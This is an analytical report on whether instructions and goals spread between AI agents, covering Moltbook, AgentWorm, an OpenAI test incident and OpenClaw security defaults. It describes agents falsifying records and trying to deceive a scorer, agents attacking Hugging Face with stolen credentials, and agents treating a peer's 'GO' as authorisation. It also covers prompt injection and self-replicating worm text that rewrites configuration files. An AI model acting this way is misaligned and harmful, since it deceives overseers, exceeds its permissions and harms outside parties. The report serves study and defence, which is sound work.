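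The source of the phrase "my human" is better documented. Moltbook's skill file suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today", and "my human" appeared in 17.2% of content before the outage. Many agents apparently followed this suggestion, which came from the site rather than from other agents.

### Hostile posts and the votes they drew

*Agents in the Wild* looked for attacks in 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from 27,269 agents over nine days. A program that matched text patterns flagged 15,915 attacks. Of these, 61.5% were "API injection", meaning ready-made commands to the site's programming interface, such as a command to follow a certain account. Social engineering, which tries to persuade the reader, made up 31.9%, and prompt injection only 3.7%.

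The last figure understates how common prompt injection was. Under this report's definition, a command planted in a post for agents to carry out is prompt injection, so much of the API category also qualifies. The shares measure how often people or agents tried each kind of attack, not how often it worked.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues stress that attack posts averaged 309 points, six times the average of 51 for normal posts. But much of the difference comes from the site's four highest-scoring posts, which received almost 2.8 million points in total. The researchers labelled all four as social engineering. Even if all 15,915 attacks were separate posts, those four would account for more than half of attack posts' points. Without them, attack posts would average less than three times as many points as normal posts.

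Three of the four posts came from accounts named SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan. Li identifies these and a fourth account as a probable bot farm run by one operator. The four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February, and they wrote nearly all of theirs on that day. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Votes could also be manipulated, since one agent had posted working code for casting many at once. High scores are therefore poor evidence that other agents liked these posts, let alone that they adopted the aims in them.

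Replies are slightly better evidence. Of the replies to attack posts, 4.9% were compliant, 7.5% were defensive and 17.0% discussed the content as philosophy. But an agent can agree in a comment and do nothing, or follow an instruction without commenting.

The study's best-known figure is that only 4.1% of pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions. Zhang, Mei and colleagues conclude that the agents' society was an illusion. Low reciprocity doesn't rule out spread, because an instruction needs to travel only one way. Ben's agent can catch the tip about dates from Ana's without ever replying. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) summarises work by Williams and Ferdinand, who also found low reciprocity, but found that nearly all active agents became connected within a day. The agents may therefore have been well placed to pass things on even if they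 had no real conversations.

### What the count of 506 injections measures

Riegler and Gautam (2026), at the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway, examined 19,802 posts from Moltbook's first three days. Their *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, dated 31 January, found that 506 of the posts, or 2.6%, contained hidden instructions for AI readers. Warnings about spread repeatedly cite this figure. A single account, "thehackerman", wrote 60 of the 506, nearly all with the same text asking agents to upvote the post and follow a particular account.

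The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites the 506 hostile texts as a sign that the risk "isn't hypothetical", shortly after warning that one injection could spread through the whole ecosystem. The count doesn't support that warning, because it only measures how many hostile texts were available for agents to read. Counting infections would require knowing which agents read a text, which obeyed it and which passed it on.

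The post from "thehackerman" asked for votes and followers but didn't ask agents to repeat it. If every reader had obeyed, more agents would have seen the post, but none would have repeated it. The same account posted all 59 duplicates, so they aren't evidence that the post spread between agents.

Simula's published summary of the report nevertheless calls manipulation between AIs "both effective and scalable", because one account made most of the attempts of certain kinds. That shows how active the account was, but not whether its attempts worked. Riegler said in a later interview that people were also manipulating the bots, according to Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*.

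Exposure is hard to measure. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study on a personal website, reports that about 10% of items were injection attempts, four times Simula's figure. The two figures come from different samples and probably use different definitions of injection.

### Whether readers obeyed

In the most direct test, Zenity Labs published posts containing a harmless link and recorded the visits. In less than a week, visits came from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries. This is evidence that a stranger's post could make agents act. The result falls well short of AgentWorm's, though, because agents ordinarily open links while browsing, and getting them to do so takes much less persuasion than getting them to rewrite a configuration file. The number of addresses also may not match the number of agents, since one agent may use several addresses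 and several agents may share one.

Most of the visits came from a broadcast by Zenity's researchers, who ran multiple accounts, posted repeatedly and voted for their own posts. They report that other agents republished variations of their content, and give three examples, each of which might be the first step in a spread between agents. But they don't say how many such posts there were, whether the copies drew in further agents, or whether an owner had asked for them. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has some interest in the danger being real, although it also reports finding no large-scale cooperation between agents.

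Its account of the forum suggests two reasons a chain would have been hard to start. Cryptocurrency ads filled the feed so quickly that a new post stayed visible for a few minutes at most, while agents checked in at most once every half-hour. By then, Moltbook was also suspending accounts that posted duplicate text, which would hinder an instruction that relied on exact copying.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) searched Moltbook's posts and found several attempts at self-replicating text, but no evidence of "very successful" spread. This doesn't rule out an instruction that passed from one agent to another once or twice and then stopped.

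The researchers also tested the forum format in the laboratory. In their main experiment, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost everything except their files. A language model rewrote self-replicating texts over many rounds, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best. Some of these texts survived ten hops from one agent to the next. The researchers then built a local copy of Moltbook, where agents had to pass the text on through public posts. There, the same procedure failed to produce a text that spread. Agents trusted a forum post less than a direct message, and unrelated posts competed for their attention. When a post did persuade one agent to pass the text on, that agent's posts diluted it so much that no other agent picked it up.

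The text spread moderately in only one case, on the model Gemini 3 Flash. In that case, the agent followed the text and ran a script that overwrote SOUL.md with the infected version. Because an ordinary program did the copying, the wording could not change. This resembles AgentWorm's results with skills, in which a fixed package also spread better than a retold message.

### Moods and goals

A goal could have spread on Moltbook without anyone planting an instruction. The closest evidence comes from a study of emotion, *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026), which examined almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments. Negative posts drew many more replies than others, but the replies were mostly neutral, and the researchers found little sign that negativity carried over from one day to the next.

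*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found some evidence to the contrary. Early hostile posts in a thread made later replies more hostile, and agents whose posts won many upvotes drifted from their declared personalities. The two studies' findings are compatible if hostility spreads within a thread and fades once the agents leave it. An agent that answers rudely because the conversation is rude has not adopted a new goal. To do so, it would have to keep the goal in its files or act on it elsewhere, and neither study shows agents doing this.

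These methods could also have missed a goal that changed as it spread. In the paired experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues started one chain with a message about American dominance. Some hops later, the agents were telling one another that their existence depended on the Linux operating system and a common type of processor. The message was still spreading, but it was no longer political, so a keyword search like Li's would have stopped detecting it.

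### Theatre or a working channel

Many observers concluded that people were performing through their agents on Moltbook. The evidence for human involvement is strong. It includes the dictated posts and the bot farm, and Zhang, Mei and colleagues found signs of coordination in 13.7% of agents. In the largest case, 136 account names posted the same text about minting a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times. One owner running a script is a more likely explanation for this than text spreading from agent to agent.

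Security researchers had a different concern from the start, that agents with access to their owners' files would read text from strangers and sometimes obey it. Willison dismissed the posts as "complete slop", but Fortune (2026) reported that he had also described the site as his pick for the project most likely to end in a "Challenger disaster", a reference to the 1986 space shuttle explosion. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned of "chatbot transmitted disease", according to another Fortune article (2026). The risk they described doesn't depend on agents having beliefs or writing their own posts.

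Both views can be right. People wrote or prompted many of the famous posts, and Zenity's test shows that agents would still act on what they read. But the evidence for spread so far establishes only the first step, from a post to an agent that reads it. The only evidence for the next step, from that reader to another agent, is a handful of republished posts, and there is no good evidence for any later steps. The lack of a recorded outbreak is only mildly reassuring, because most researchers could see what agents posted but not what the agents had read or what had changed in their files.

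### What became of the site

Li wrote that Moltbook had largely wound down by 6 February, but its reported totals kept rising. When Meta announced its purchase of the site on 10 March, Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million registered agents and 2 million posts, according to TechRadar, although two independent studies had found far fewer active agents. Associated Press' *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026) reported that the site had since fixed the security holes Wiz found. Meta hired Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr, and OpenAI had hired Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, the month before. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Steinberger would work on personal agents that interact with one another to do useful things for people.

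## Did OpenAI's agents spread a goal through their message board?

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents began writing to one another during a test in which each was meant to work alone. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Plans and working habits clearly passed from agent to agent, and the records of this are more detailed than any from Moltbook. It is harder to tell whether goals also spread, because the agents already had much the same goals before they made contact.

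Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns of misbehavior behind it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what three outside researchers found in the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

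### An impossible test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software in a specified way and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Some of the tasks have no solution. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some of them noticed traces of other agents working at the same time. The isolation failed, and on the evening of 8 July one agent with an impossible task left a message asking for ideas.

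Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, the total was over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards switched off. In its technical report, OpenAI says agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

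### What a newcomer read

An agent new to the board found a long list of terse messages in capitals and abbreviations, many addressed to particular agents. Agents often asked questions on the first evening. Later, they mostly shared findings and ideas, usually about cheating. Wijk and colleagues counted about 37,000 messages with findings or ideas, 19,000 with questions or requests, and 3,800 about coordination, such as claiming a job or telling others to wait. Newcomers often understood messages that seem to have too little context to make sense. The investigators suggest this was because the agents ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

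The board also exposed newcomers to a false belief. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they thought the scorer would read a record of each agent's actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They got this idea from the published paper on ExploitGym, and their task instructions contained a similar warning. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so they could have submitted their flags and passed. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days working on ways to deceive the scorer, and some falsified parts of their own records. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would fail it whatever it did.

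This belief was in the message that did most to organise the board. About ten hours after the board began, a second agent introduced itself to the founder. It had the same task and a much larger budget, so it could run for much longer. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects and told it that the scorer was strict. The second agent took over the work and became the board's main coordinator.

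The investigators also traced how a habit spread. On 10 July, an agent that found the main list too crowded set up its own mailbox and asked others to leave replies there. Hours later, another agent examined a mailbox of this kind, reasoned that it would be easier to read than the full list, and made its own. By 13 July, mailboxes held more than 19,000 entries. Not every mailbox was a copy, since another agent had made one on 9 July that nobody used. In the traced case, the records show what the agent read, what it reasoned and what it then did, which researchers could not see on Moltbook.

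Signing messages cryptographically was a second habit that spread. Some agents began doing it after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, so that readers could check who wrote each message. Within about two and a half hours of the first signature key, 19 agents had posted keys of their own. At least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Handing out the work

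The main coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that nine had received an assignment from the coordinator, either directly or through other agents. Agents also used a small set of words to manage shared work, including HOLD, STOP and VETO. These sometimes worked well. Before replacing an absent teammate's file, one agent announced a countdown and waited for objections. But another allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before a riskier step.

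The attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July, when the board's founder saw that the site held a restricted dataset that might be useful and asked whether anyone had login credentials. Another agent found some the next day and posted them, and early on 11 July it found a way to extract data from the company's servers. A third agent did the same and posted the result. A fourth judged this more important than its current project, raised an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work. The share of agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%.

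Most agents joined the attack without an order. The investigators had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their motives, with more than one label allowed. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, but the first two motives were far more common than the others, so most of these agents apparently joined because they thought the attack would help them pass.

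### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the board's experiments could make the agent that ran them fail its own task. The coordinator told certain agents to act as recruiters. These recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer for the experiments.

One agent, KAM1196A, agreed to such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that KAM1196A was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A, which had earlier reasoned, "We should obey collective," wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness and the value to others favoured going ahead. It decided to do so, though the investigators could not confirm that it did.

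In another case, the agent approving an experiment told the volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". The volunteer believed it was poisoned, reasoned that it could not repair its own position, and agreed. A third agent had a very large budget left and worried that ending its run early was not worth it. Other agents urged it to go ahead, and it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The investigators found this case late and could not determine how the experiment ended.

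The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment prepared to run a version of it at the end of its own task. It then estimated that the risk of failing outweighed the likely benefit and removed the experiment minutes before submitting. By then, other agents had taken up the idea. The coordinator later read their reports and assigned new agents to continue the work and find volunteers.

### Agents that refused

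A few agents refused to take part in the attack. One identified another agent's uploads as malicious and decided to stay away. OpenAI quotes two more that read the board and declined, one because the attack was "clearly unethical" and the other because it was plainly hacking. Some also took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

More often, an agent objected to one step and carried on with the rest. One agent could shut down or delete Hugging Face's servers and decided not to, but it kept using the stolen credentials. Another found that it could email the owner of a private dataset and asked other agents on the board for consent. An agent that had probably joined the attack too vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. Agents could therefore also pass restraint to each other, at least on a narrow point.

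The investigators searched all their transcripts for agents that tried to warn a person. They found none, though between three and six agents considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. Others reported their concerns to the message board, treating it as the proper authority.

Over 90% of the 533 agents on the board when the attack began soon joined it. Most of the roughly 500 agents that never joined had therefore presumably stopped running by then or arrived after activity had died down, so it would be a mistake to count them as refusals.

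### Coordination and goal spread

Agents coordinate when they already want the same result and use messages to share information or divide the work. In goal spread, a message gives an agent a new goal. The two can look alike because coordination can also give an agent new plans. For example, if a colleague mentions that a shop sells the part you need, you now intend to visit that shop, but you already wanted the part.

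Much of what happened on the board fits the shop example. Nearly all the agents had a task from the same test, thought they faced the same scorer, and had started looking for ways to cheat before they found the board. The idea of breaking into Hugging Face was new to most of them and came from other agents' messages, so it meets the bare definition of goal spread. But they adopted it as a means to an end. The coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test, and it seemed to lose interest when agents found no connection, although its run also ended around then.

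An agent that was only coordinating should stop helping others when doing so conflicts with its own task, so the sacrifices are the best evidence that some agents had adopted the group's aim as their own. OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials for the "collective". One said it had diverged from its original task into work for the swarm.

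However, the sacrifices are weaker evidence than they seem. Recruiters chose agents that had little time left and argued that poisoned agents had no score to lose. An agent that believed this thought it was giving up very little, even if it could have passed. The false belief about the scorer may explain much of the apparent selflessness.

Training may explain more of it. OpenAI says it had trained the main research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. An agent that helps any peer that asks may be acting on a habit from training, in which case a message prompts it to act but doesn't give it a new goal. The board's history supports this. During training in May, agents of the same kind had begun leaving notes for one another. OpenAI erased those messages in early July when it rebuilt the system that held them, and the tests resumed on 7 July. In little more than a day,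 agents had started two new boards, and the founder of the second did not know about the first. No message could have passed the idea from the old notes to the new boards, so the agents must already have been inclined to communicate this way.

The agents most clearly influenced what their peers would allow themselves to do. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped, reasoning that its instructions did not cover doing real harm to outsiders. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent welcomed this as authorisation and continued, though its peer had no authority to give it. A different agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part in the attack. Both agents already had a reason to attack, and other agents'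 words or example helped them set aside a reason not to. AgentWorm relied on a similar mistake, when Bob accepted that Alice had the right to tell him how to configure himself.

It is hard to measure how much the board changed these agents because there was no comparison group. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators found their main set of transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board. These agents were the most inclined to look for a way around their task. OpenAI also found that agents that used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning mainly drove the incident. Agents that never found the board may have been different from the start.

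### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They accepted no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The company gave them roughly 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They estimate that these transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the message board.

OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. Their remit did not include how the behavior had arisen in training, and the company withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Those details matter for judging whether the agents adopted a new aim or followed an old habit. OpenAI had also deactivated the main model, so the investigators could not test how it would have behaved without the message board.

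OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside investigators' report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

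Most transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, to search and summarise them. These assistants made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, which the investigators suspect made the agents look better intentioned or better coordinated than they were. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception by the assistants but could not rule it out. They also found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all small and obvious tests. The broad sequence of events is well supported, because the messages survive and OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the same attack, but claims about why the agents acted as they did are less secure.

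### OpenClaw agents in a shared chat

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied agents more like the ones people install for themselves. In February 2026, they set up six OpenClaw agents on two Discord chat servers. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts and unrestricted command-line access. For two weeks, 20 researchers talked to them and tried to make them fail.

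The failures that Shapira and colleagues report include unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another and agents sharing libellous claims. This is evidence that agents can pick up unsafe practices from each other outside a single company's test. But most of the agents' actions began with a person's request, and people gave most of the high-level direction. The agents seldom used their heartbeats or scheduled tasks to act alone, even when their owners told them to work independently, so people may have helped unsafe practices spread between them.

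One of their cases is a clearer example of an agent taking up a stranger's aim than most of the events on OpenAI's board. A researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, Ash eventually suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. It asked her to confirm, and when she did, it reset the account and lost access to its own mail. Ash's owner had no interest in protecting her secret and lost a working email account, so a shared aim can't explain what Ash did. The aim came from a person, however, so the case does not show that another agent could have persuaded Ash in the same way.

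Shapira and colleagues also report attempts that failed. They were looking for examples of what can go wrong and did not try to estimate how often attacks work. They gave strangers direct access to the agents, against OpenClaw's security advice. Their cases therefore show that these failures can happen, but are weak evidence of how common they would be among agents with more careful owners.

### From a shared workplace to the open web

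OpenAI's agents had unusually good conditions for influencing one another. Nearly all ran on one model, they had related tasks, many could run for days, and none had an owner waiting for it to do something else. A plan for gaming the scorer was useful to almost every agent that read it. On a public forum, the same post would reach agents with unrelated jobs, running on different models. Most would have no use for it, including Ana's agent, which checks the forum between errands and has no scorer.

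The safeguards differed too. OpenAI later tested the model's tendency to break into computer systems during ExploitGym and found that running it with the public ChatGPT service's software and standing instructions could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. People who run agents on their own computers may use neither, so this figure doesn't directly apply to them.

Shared storage can carry material between models trained differently. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running on another of its internal models found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain access to the company's systems. But these agents belonged to one company and worked on its network. Neither they nor the agents in Shapira and colleagues' chat servers had to persuade a stranger's agent on the open web to follow an instruction and recruit another agent.

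## Why does it matter that novices run agents on their own computers?

OpenAI could search its agents' transcripts and deactivate the model that most of them ran on. Nobody can do that for thousands of OpenClaw agents on computers in private homes. Warnings about an outbreak therefore often focus on local agents whose owners know little about security. The argument has five parts:

- Local agents hold real passwords and keys.
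- They run for long periods with nobody watching.
- They install skills that strangers wrote.
- They keep the settings they came with.
- They have no administrator to update them or notice that something is wrong.

Some features of a novice's setup affect how much harm an infection does more than how likely it is to spread. To pass on the infection, an agent needs only a way to post, and a file it can write to if the infection is to last. Access to the owner's bank password doesn't help the infection spread. Skills, default settings and the lack of an administrator matter more for spread, because they affect how easily an agent gets infected and how long it stays infected.

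### Access without supervision

The claim about passwords is well supported. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* that an OpenClaw agent normally runs directly on the host computer and can read whatever its owner can read. They also found that OpenClaw often kept secrets such as access keys in unencrypted files. A hostile text could get the agent to read, compress and upload a private key using only ordinary tools. By the end of April 2026, OpenClaw had begun replacing stored secrets with references to keep the secrets out of prompts and logs.

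Agents also do things that their owners would probably have stopped. Willison (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected the change, the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. In August, Willison quoted another agent, which had found that a gym's booking site let anyone cancel other people's reservations. It tried this on the person at the top of the waiting list, then reported that its owner had moved up from fourth place to third. That agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so using a strong model did not prevent this.

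Neither case involved an instruction spreading between agents. But an agent that can publish a blog post unsupervised can publish a self-replicating instruction the same way. It is less clear how often unattended agents act on their own, since the ones Shapira and colleagues studied seldom did.

### Written rules, blocked commands and the sandbox

The easiest protection to add is a written rule in the agent's configuration files. Zhang and colleagues tested three sets of rules against AgentWorm on four of their five models, basing each set on advice that OpenClaw users had published. The mildest required the agent to be careful with external actions and never to run commands from untrusted content. The next added that web pages, emails and other people's messages are data, not instructions. The strictest also barred the kind of change that lets AgentWorm take hold, in which the agent edits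 its own configuration files because of instructions in a message, a web page or a skill's setup directions.

Without these rules, the worm completed all three phases in 65% of trials on these models. The success rate fell to 55% with the mildest rules, 53% with the middle set and 37% with the strictest. Even under the strictest rules, the worm succeeded in half the trials that used skills, 35% of those that used direct messages and 25% of those that used web pages. In trials that used skills, it succeeded more often under the middle set (75%) than under the mildest (65%), but with only 60 trials for each, the difference could easily be chance.

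The agents' traces suggest that the rules often failed because a model would read the owner's rule and the worm's text in the same file, give them equal authority, and follow the more specific one. That was often the worm's text, because it was a series of concrete steps.

OpenClaw also has controls that don't depend on the model's judgement. An owner can limit the agent to a list of approved commands or remove its access to the command line. In the trials, the approved commands could only read files and report simple facts such as the date. The sandbox confines the agent's tools, including those that edit files, to a sealed container.

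| Control | Text saved in AGENTS.md | Command carried out | Text sent on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands brought the worm's overall success rate to zero, but only because Zhang and colleagues required an attack to complete all three phases to count as a success. The agents still saved the worm's text and sent it to others almost as often as before, so they could spread the worm without showing visible effects. OpenClaw edits files with a separate tool, which the restriction doesn't cover.

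With the sandbox on, the agent's edits to AGENTS.md never reached the real file, so the worm was gone at the next restart. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Sandboxing*, a sandboxed agent works in a separate workspace by default, but the owner can give it write access to the real one. The worm's edits would then presumably survive. The sandbox may also do little to stop an agent from repeating a text during the conversation in which it first read it. The trials tested for spread only after a restart, so they would have missed any spread during that first conversation.

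### What owners had switched on

To find out whether people used these controls, Zhang and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for public OpenClaw settings files. On 27 April 2026 they found 104, and had 82 left after removing duplicates and files their software couldn't read. The 104 included 36 backups of settings people had used and 14 files from active deployments. Most of the others were templates.

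None of the 36 backups or 14 active deployments had the sandbox turned on or the agent's commands restricted. Yet 29 of the 36 backups required a login at the gateway, the part of OpenClaw that accepts connections, so most of these owners had thought about security. Only two of the 14 active deployments required a login there.

A login keeps strangers from connecting to an agent and giving it instructions. It doesn't stop AgentWorm, whose text arrives in a chat message, web page or skill that the agent reads while working for its owner. Owners may have focused on securing the login because controlling who can use a program is usually enough for other software. An ordinary word processor, for example, doesn't follow instructions in the documents it opens.

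The sample is so small that, by Zhang and colleagues' estimate, finding none in 36 is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. A settings file also doesn't show whether the owner has isolated the agent in some other way, such as by running it on a spare computer. But a spare computer protects only the owner's files, and the agent can still rewrite AGENTS.md and post the worm's text for others to read.

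People who publish their settings on GitHub may not be novices, either. They know how to use at least one programmer's tool, and some may have left the sandbox off on purpose to give the agent full access, so the survey is weak evidence about beginners. It does suggest that technical skill alone doesn't lead people to change the defaults, and beginners probably don't change them more often.

Beginners may be more likely to copy a ready-made personality file, and these files offer little protection. Zhang and colleagues scanned 393 of them from two large community collections. Just over half had no security rules. The rest mostly had privacy rules, such as never recording access keys in a log. Zhang and colleagues say in one place that fewer than five of the files told the agent to protect its own configuration, and in another that none did.

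### Why the controls stay off

Beginners may run OpenClaw without a sandbox simply because it is off until someone turns it on. Turning it on takes some work because, by default, the sandbox relies on Docker, a program that runs software in sealed containers, and the owner has to build the container from the command line. The new container has no network access, lacks common software that some skills need, and doesn't receive the access keys stored in the host's environment. There are good reasons for these restrictions, but a beginner who turns on the sandbox may find that several skills stop working, and turn it off again.

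Approving commands can also be a nuisance. Zhang and colleagues found 14 reports of problems with OpenClaw's approval system from February to April 2026. One owner said that approvals took 20 to 30 minutes a day and downgraded to avoid them. In a worse problem described in another report, an owner who chose "Always Allow" for a harmless command that displays the current username also unknowingly approved the program that runs all other commands. This would have removed almost all of the protection that approvals provide.

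The fourteen reports show that some owners who tried to be careful had reason to give up on the controls. We can't tell from them how many people did, and they concern command approval rather than the sandbox. Even if the approval system had worked perfectly, its users' agents could still have passed on AgentWorm.

### Defaults before and after OpenClaw 2.0

OpenClaw's developers have tightened other defaults. According to the January release notes for *clawdbot 2026.1.8*, agents no longer accept direct messages from just anyone. Ying and colleagues explain that an unknown sender now needs a pairing code. In February, OpenClaw began marking web content as untrusted before showing it to the model. AgentWorm's trials used a version from March, after both changes, and the worm still succeeded through web pages, skills and messages in a shared chat. Pairing codes don't block malicious messages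 in a group chat that the agent has already joined.

OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026, after AgentWorm's defence tests and survey. Its security notes, *v2026.8.1*, describe approvals that apply only to the exact request, command, session and person involved, which should make it harder for an attacker to reuse an old approval. But The Register, a technology news site, reported in its review that the sandbox is still not on by default, and concluded that the release made OpenClaw easier to install without making it secure by default.

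Zhang and colleagues had recommended the opposite default, with the sandbox on unless the owner turns it off. This would protect people who never open the settings. It would also break some skills for users who wouldn't know why, which may be one reason the developers haven't done it.

### Skills from strangers

Skills were AgentWorm's most successful route, and ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, has already distributed harmful ones. The best-known case is ClawHavoc, a campaign that became public in early February 2026. Many of its packages were disguised as useful tools, with instructions for the owner to first install another program, which was password-stealing software.

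Published counts of the malicious packages differ. The security company Koi Security reported 341 after checking the skills then on the marketplace, and attributed nearly all of them to ClawHavoc. Antiy, another security company, counted 1,184. Its count appears to cover every malicious package it could trace in the marketplace's history, including those already removed, so the difference doesn't show that the campaign tripled in size. Neither count measures how many people installed the packages.

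ClawHavoc was also spread by its operators, who uploaded the packages themselves. Nobody has shown that infected agents recommended the packages to other agents, which is the step AgentWorm adds. But ClawHavoc does show that an attacker could get hostile skills onto the real marketplace, which Zhang and colleagues had to assume in their laboratory.

Cisco's audit found vulnerabilities in 26% of skills. That figure refers to weaknesses rather than malicious packages. According to *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, these weaknesses could expose access keys, chat histories and financial documents.

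ClawHub scans packages automatically but, at the time of AgentWorm's study, did not require a person to review their code. In one month in spring 2026, OpenClaw's team closed more than 700 moderation issues on the marketplace, about 460 of them appeals from developers whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged. If warnings are often wrong, owners may learn to ignore them. Beginners have little else to judge a skill by, since few can read its code.

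### Nobody to install the updates

A company's IT department can update every computer it manages, but people who run agents on their own computers have to install updates themselves. OpenClaw has needed many fixes. From 10 January to 30 April 2026, the project received 1,309 security reports through GitHub, of which it published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, points out that many reports were worthless, including 95 of the 109 that their senders had rated critical. The total is therefore a poor measure of danger, but the project still published almost five advisories a day.

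One flaw from this period, listed as CVE-2026-25253 in a public register of software vulnerabilities, let an attacker take over an agent without prompt injection. According to Ying and colleagues, the owner only had to click a malicious link, which made the owner's software connect to the attacker's server and hand over the token that controlled the agent. The attacker could then run commands on the owner's computer. This kind of attack doesn't spread from agent to agent, but an attacker could use it to create the first carriers, which AgentWorm's researchers did by hand.

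Another fixable flaw is more relevant to spread. OpenClaw stored messages sent from one session to another as if the user had written them, with nothing to show where they came from, according to GitLab, a software company that keeps a list of such flaws. A model reading such a message could easily treat it as an order from the owner.

An update fixes flaws like these only on the computers that install it. In February, OpenClaw (2026) added optional automatic updates, which are off by default. The project released 106 versions in about its first 230 days, more than three a week, so an owner who forgot about updates for a month could miss a dozen. Updating wouldn't necessarily remove a worm, because if AGENTS.md already contains a stranger's instruction, the new version may load it again.

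### Who the owners are

Zhang and colleagues report more than 40,000 active installations, based on OpenClaw's telemetry, but don't define "active." The project also has more than 300,000 stars on GitHub, but these are a poor guide to how many people use it, because a star is only a bookmark and many people who gave one may never have run the program. Neither number measures how much the owners know about security.

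The other evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the first owners knew more about computers than most people do. Installing OpenClaw meant typing commands, and one of its maintainers, known as Shadow, warned people who couldn't use a command line to stay away from it. But in February, Willison quoted the ai.com founder's claim that his company had made OpenClaw "easy to use without any technical skills". Willison thought the product looked like vaporware because visitors could only reserve a name.

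Version 2.0 does more to attract beginners. It can use the owner's existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription, and OpenClaw says people can finish setting up their agent by talking to it. The proportion of novices is therefore likely to grow, and the April survey of settings may describe more expert users than OpenClaw has now.

### Objections to the argument

Steinberger objects that researchers test OpenClaw in ways its makers advise against. He complains that Shapira and colleagues gave their agents broad access, disabled the guardrails and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get by default. He has a point about the guardrails, but OpenClaw does run without a sandbox by default, according to the project's own documentation. His objection also doesn't apply to AgentWorm, which infected an unmodified version of OpenClaw with default settings.

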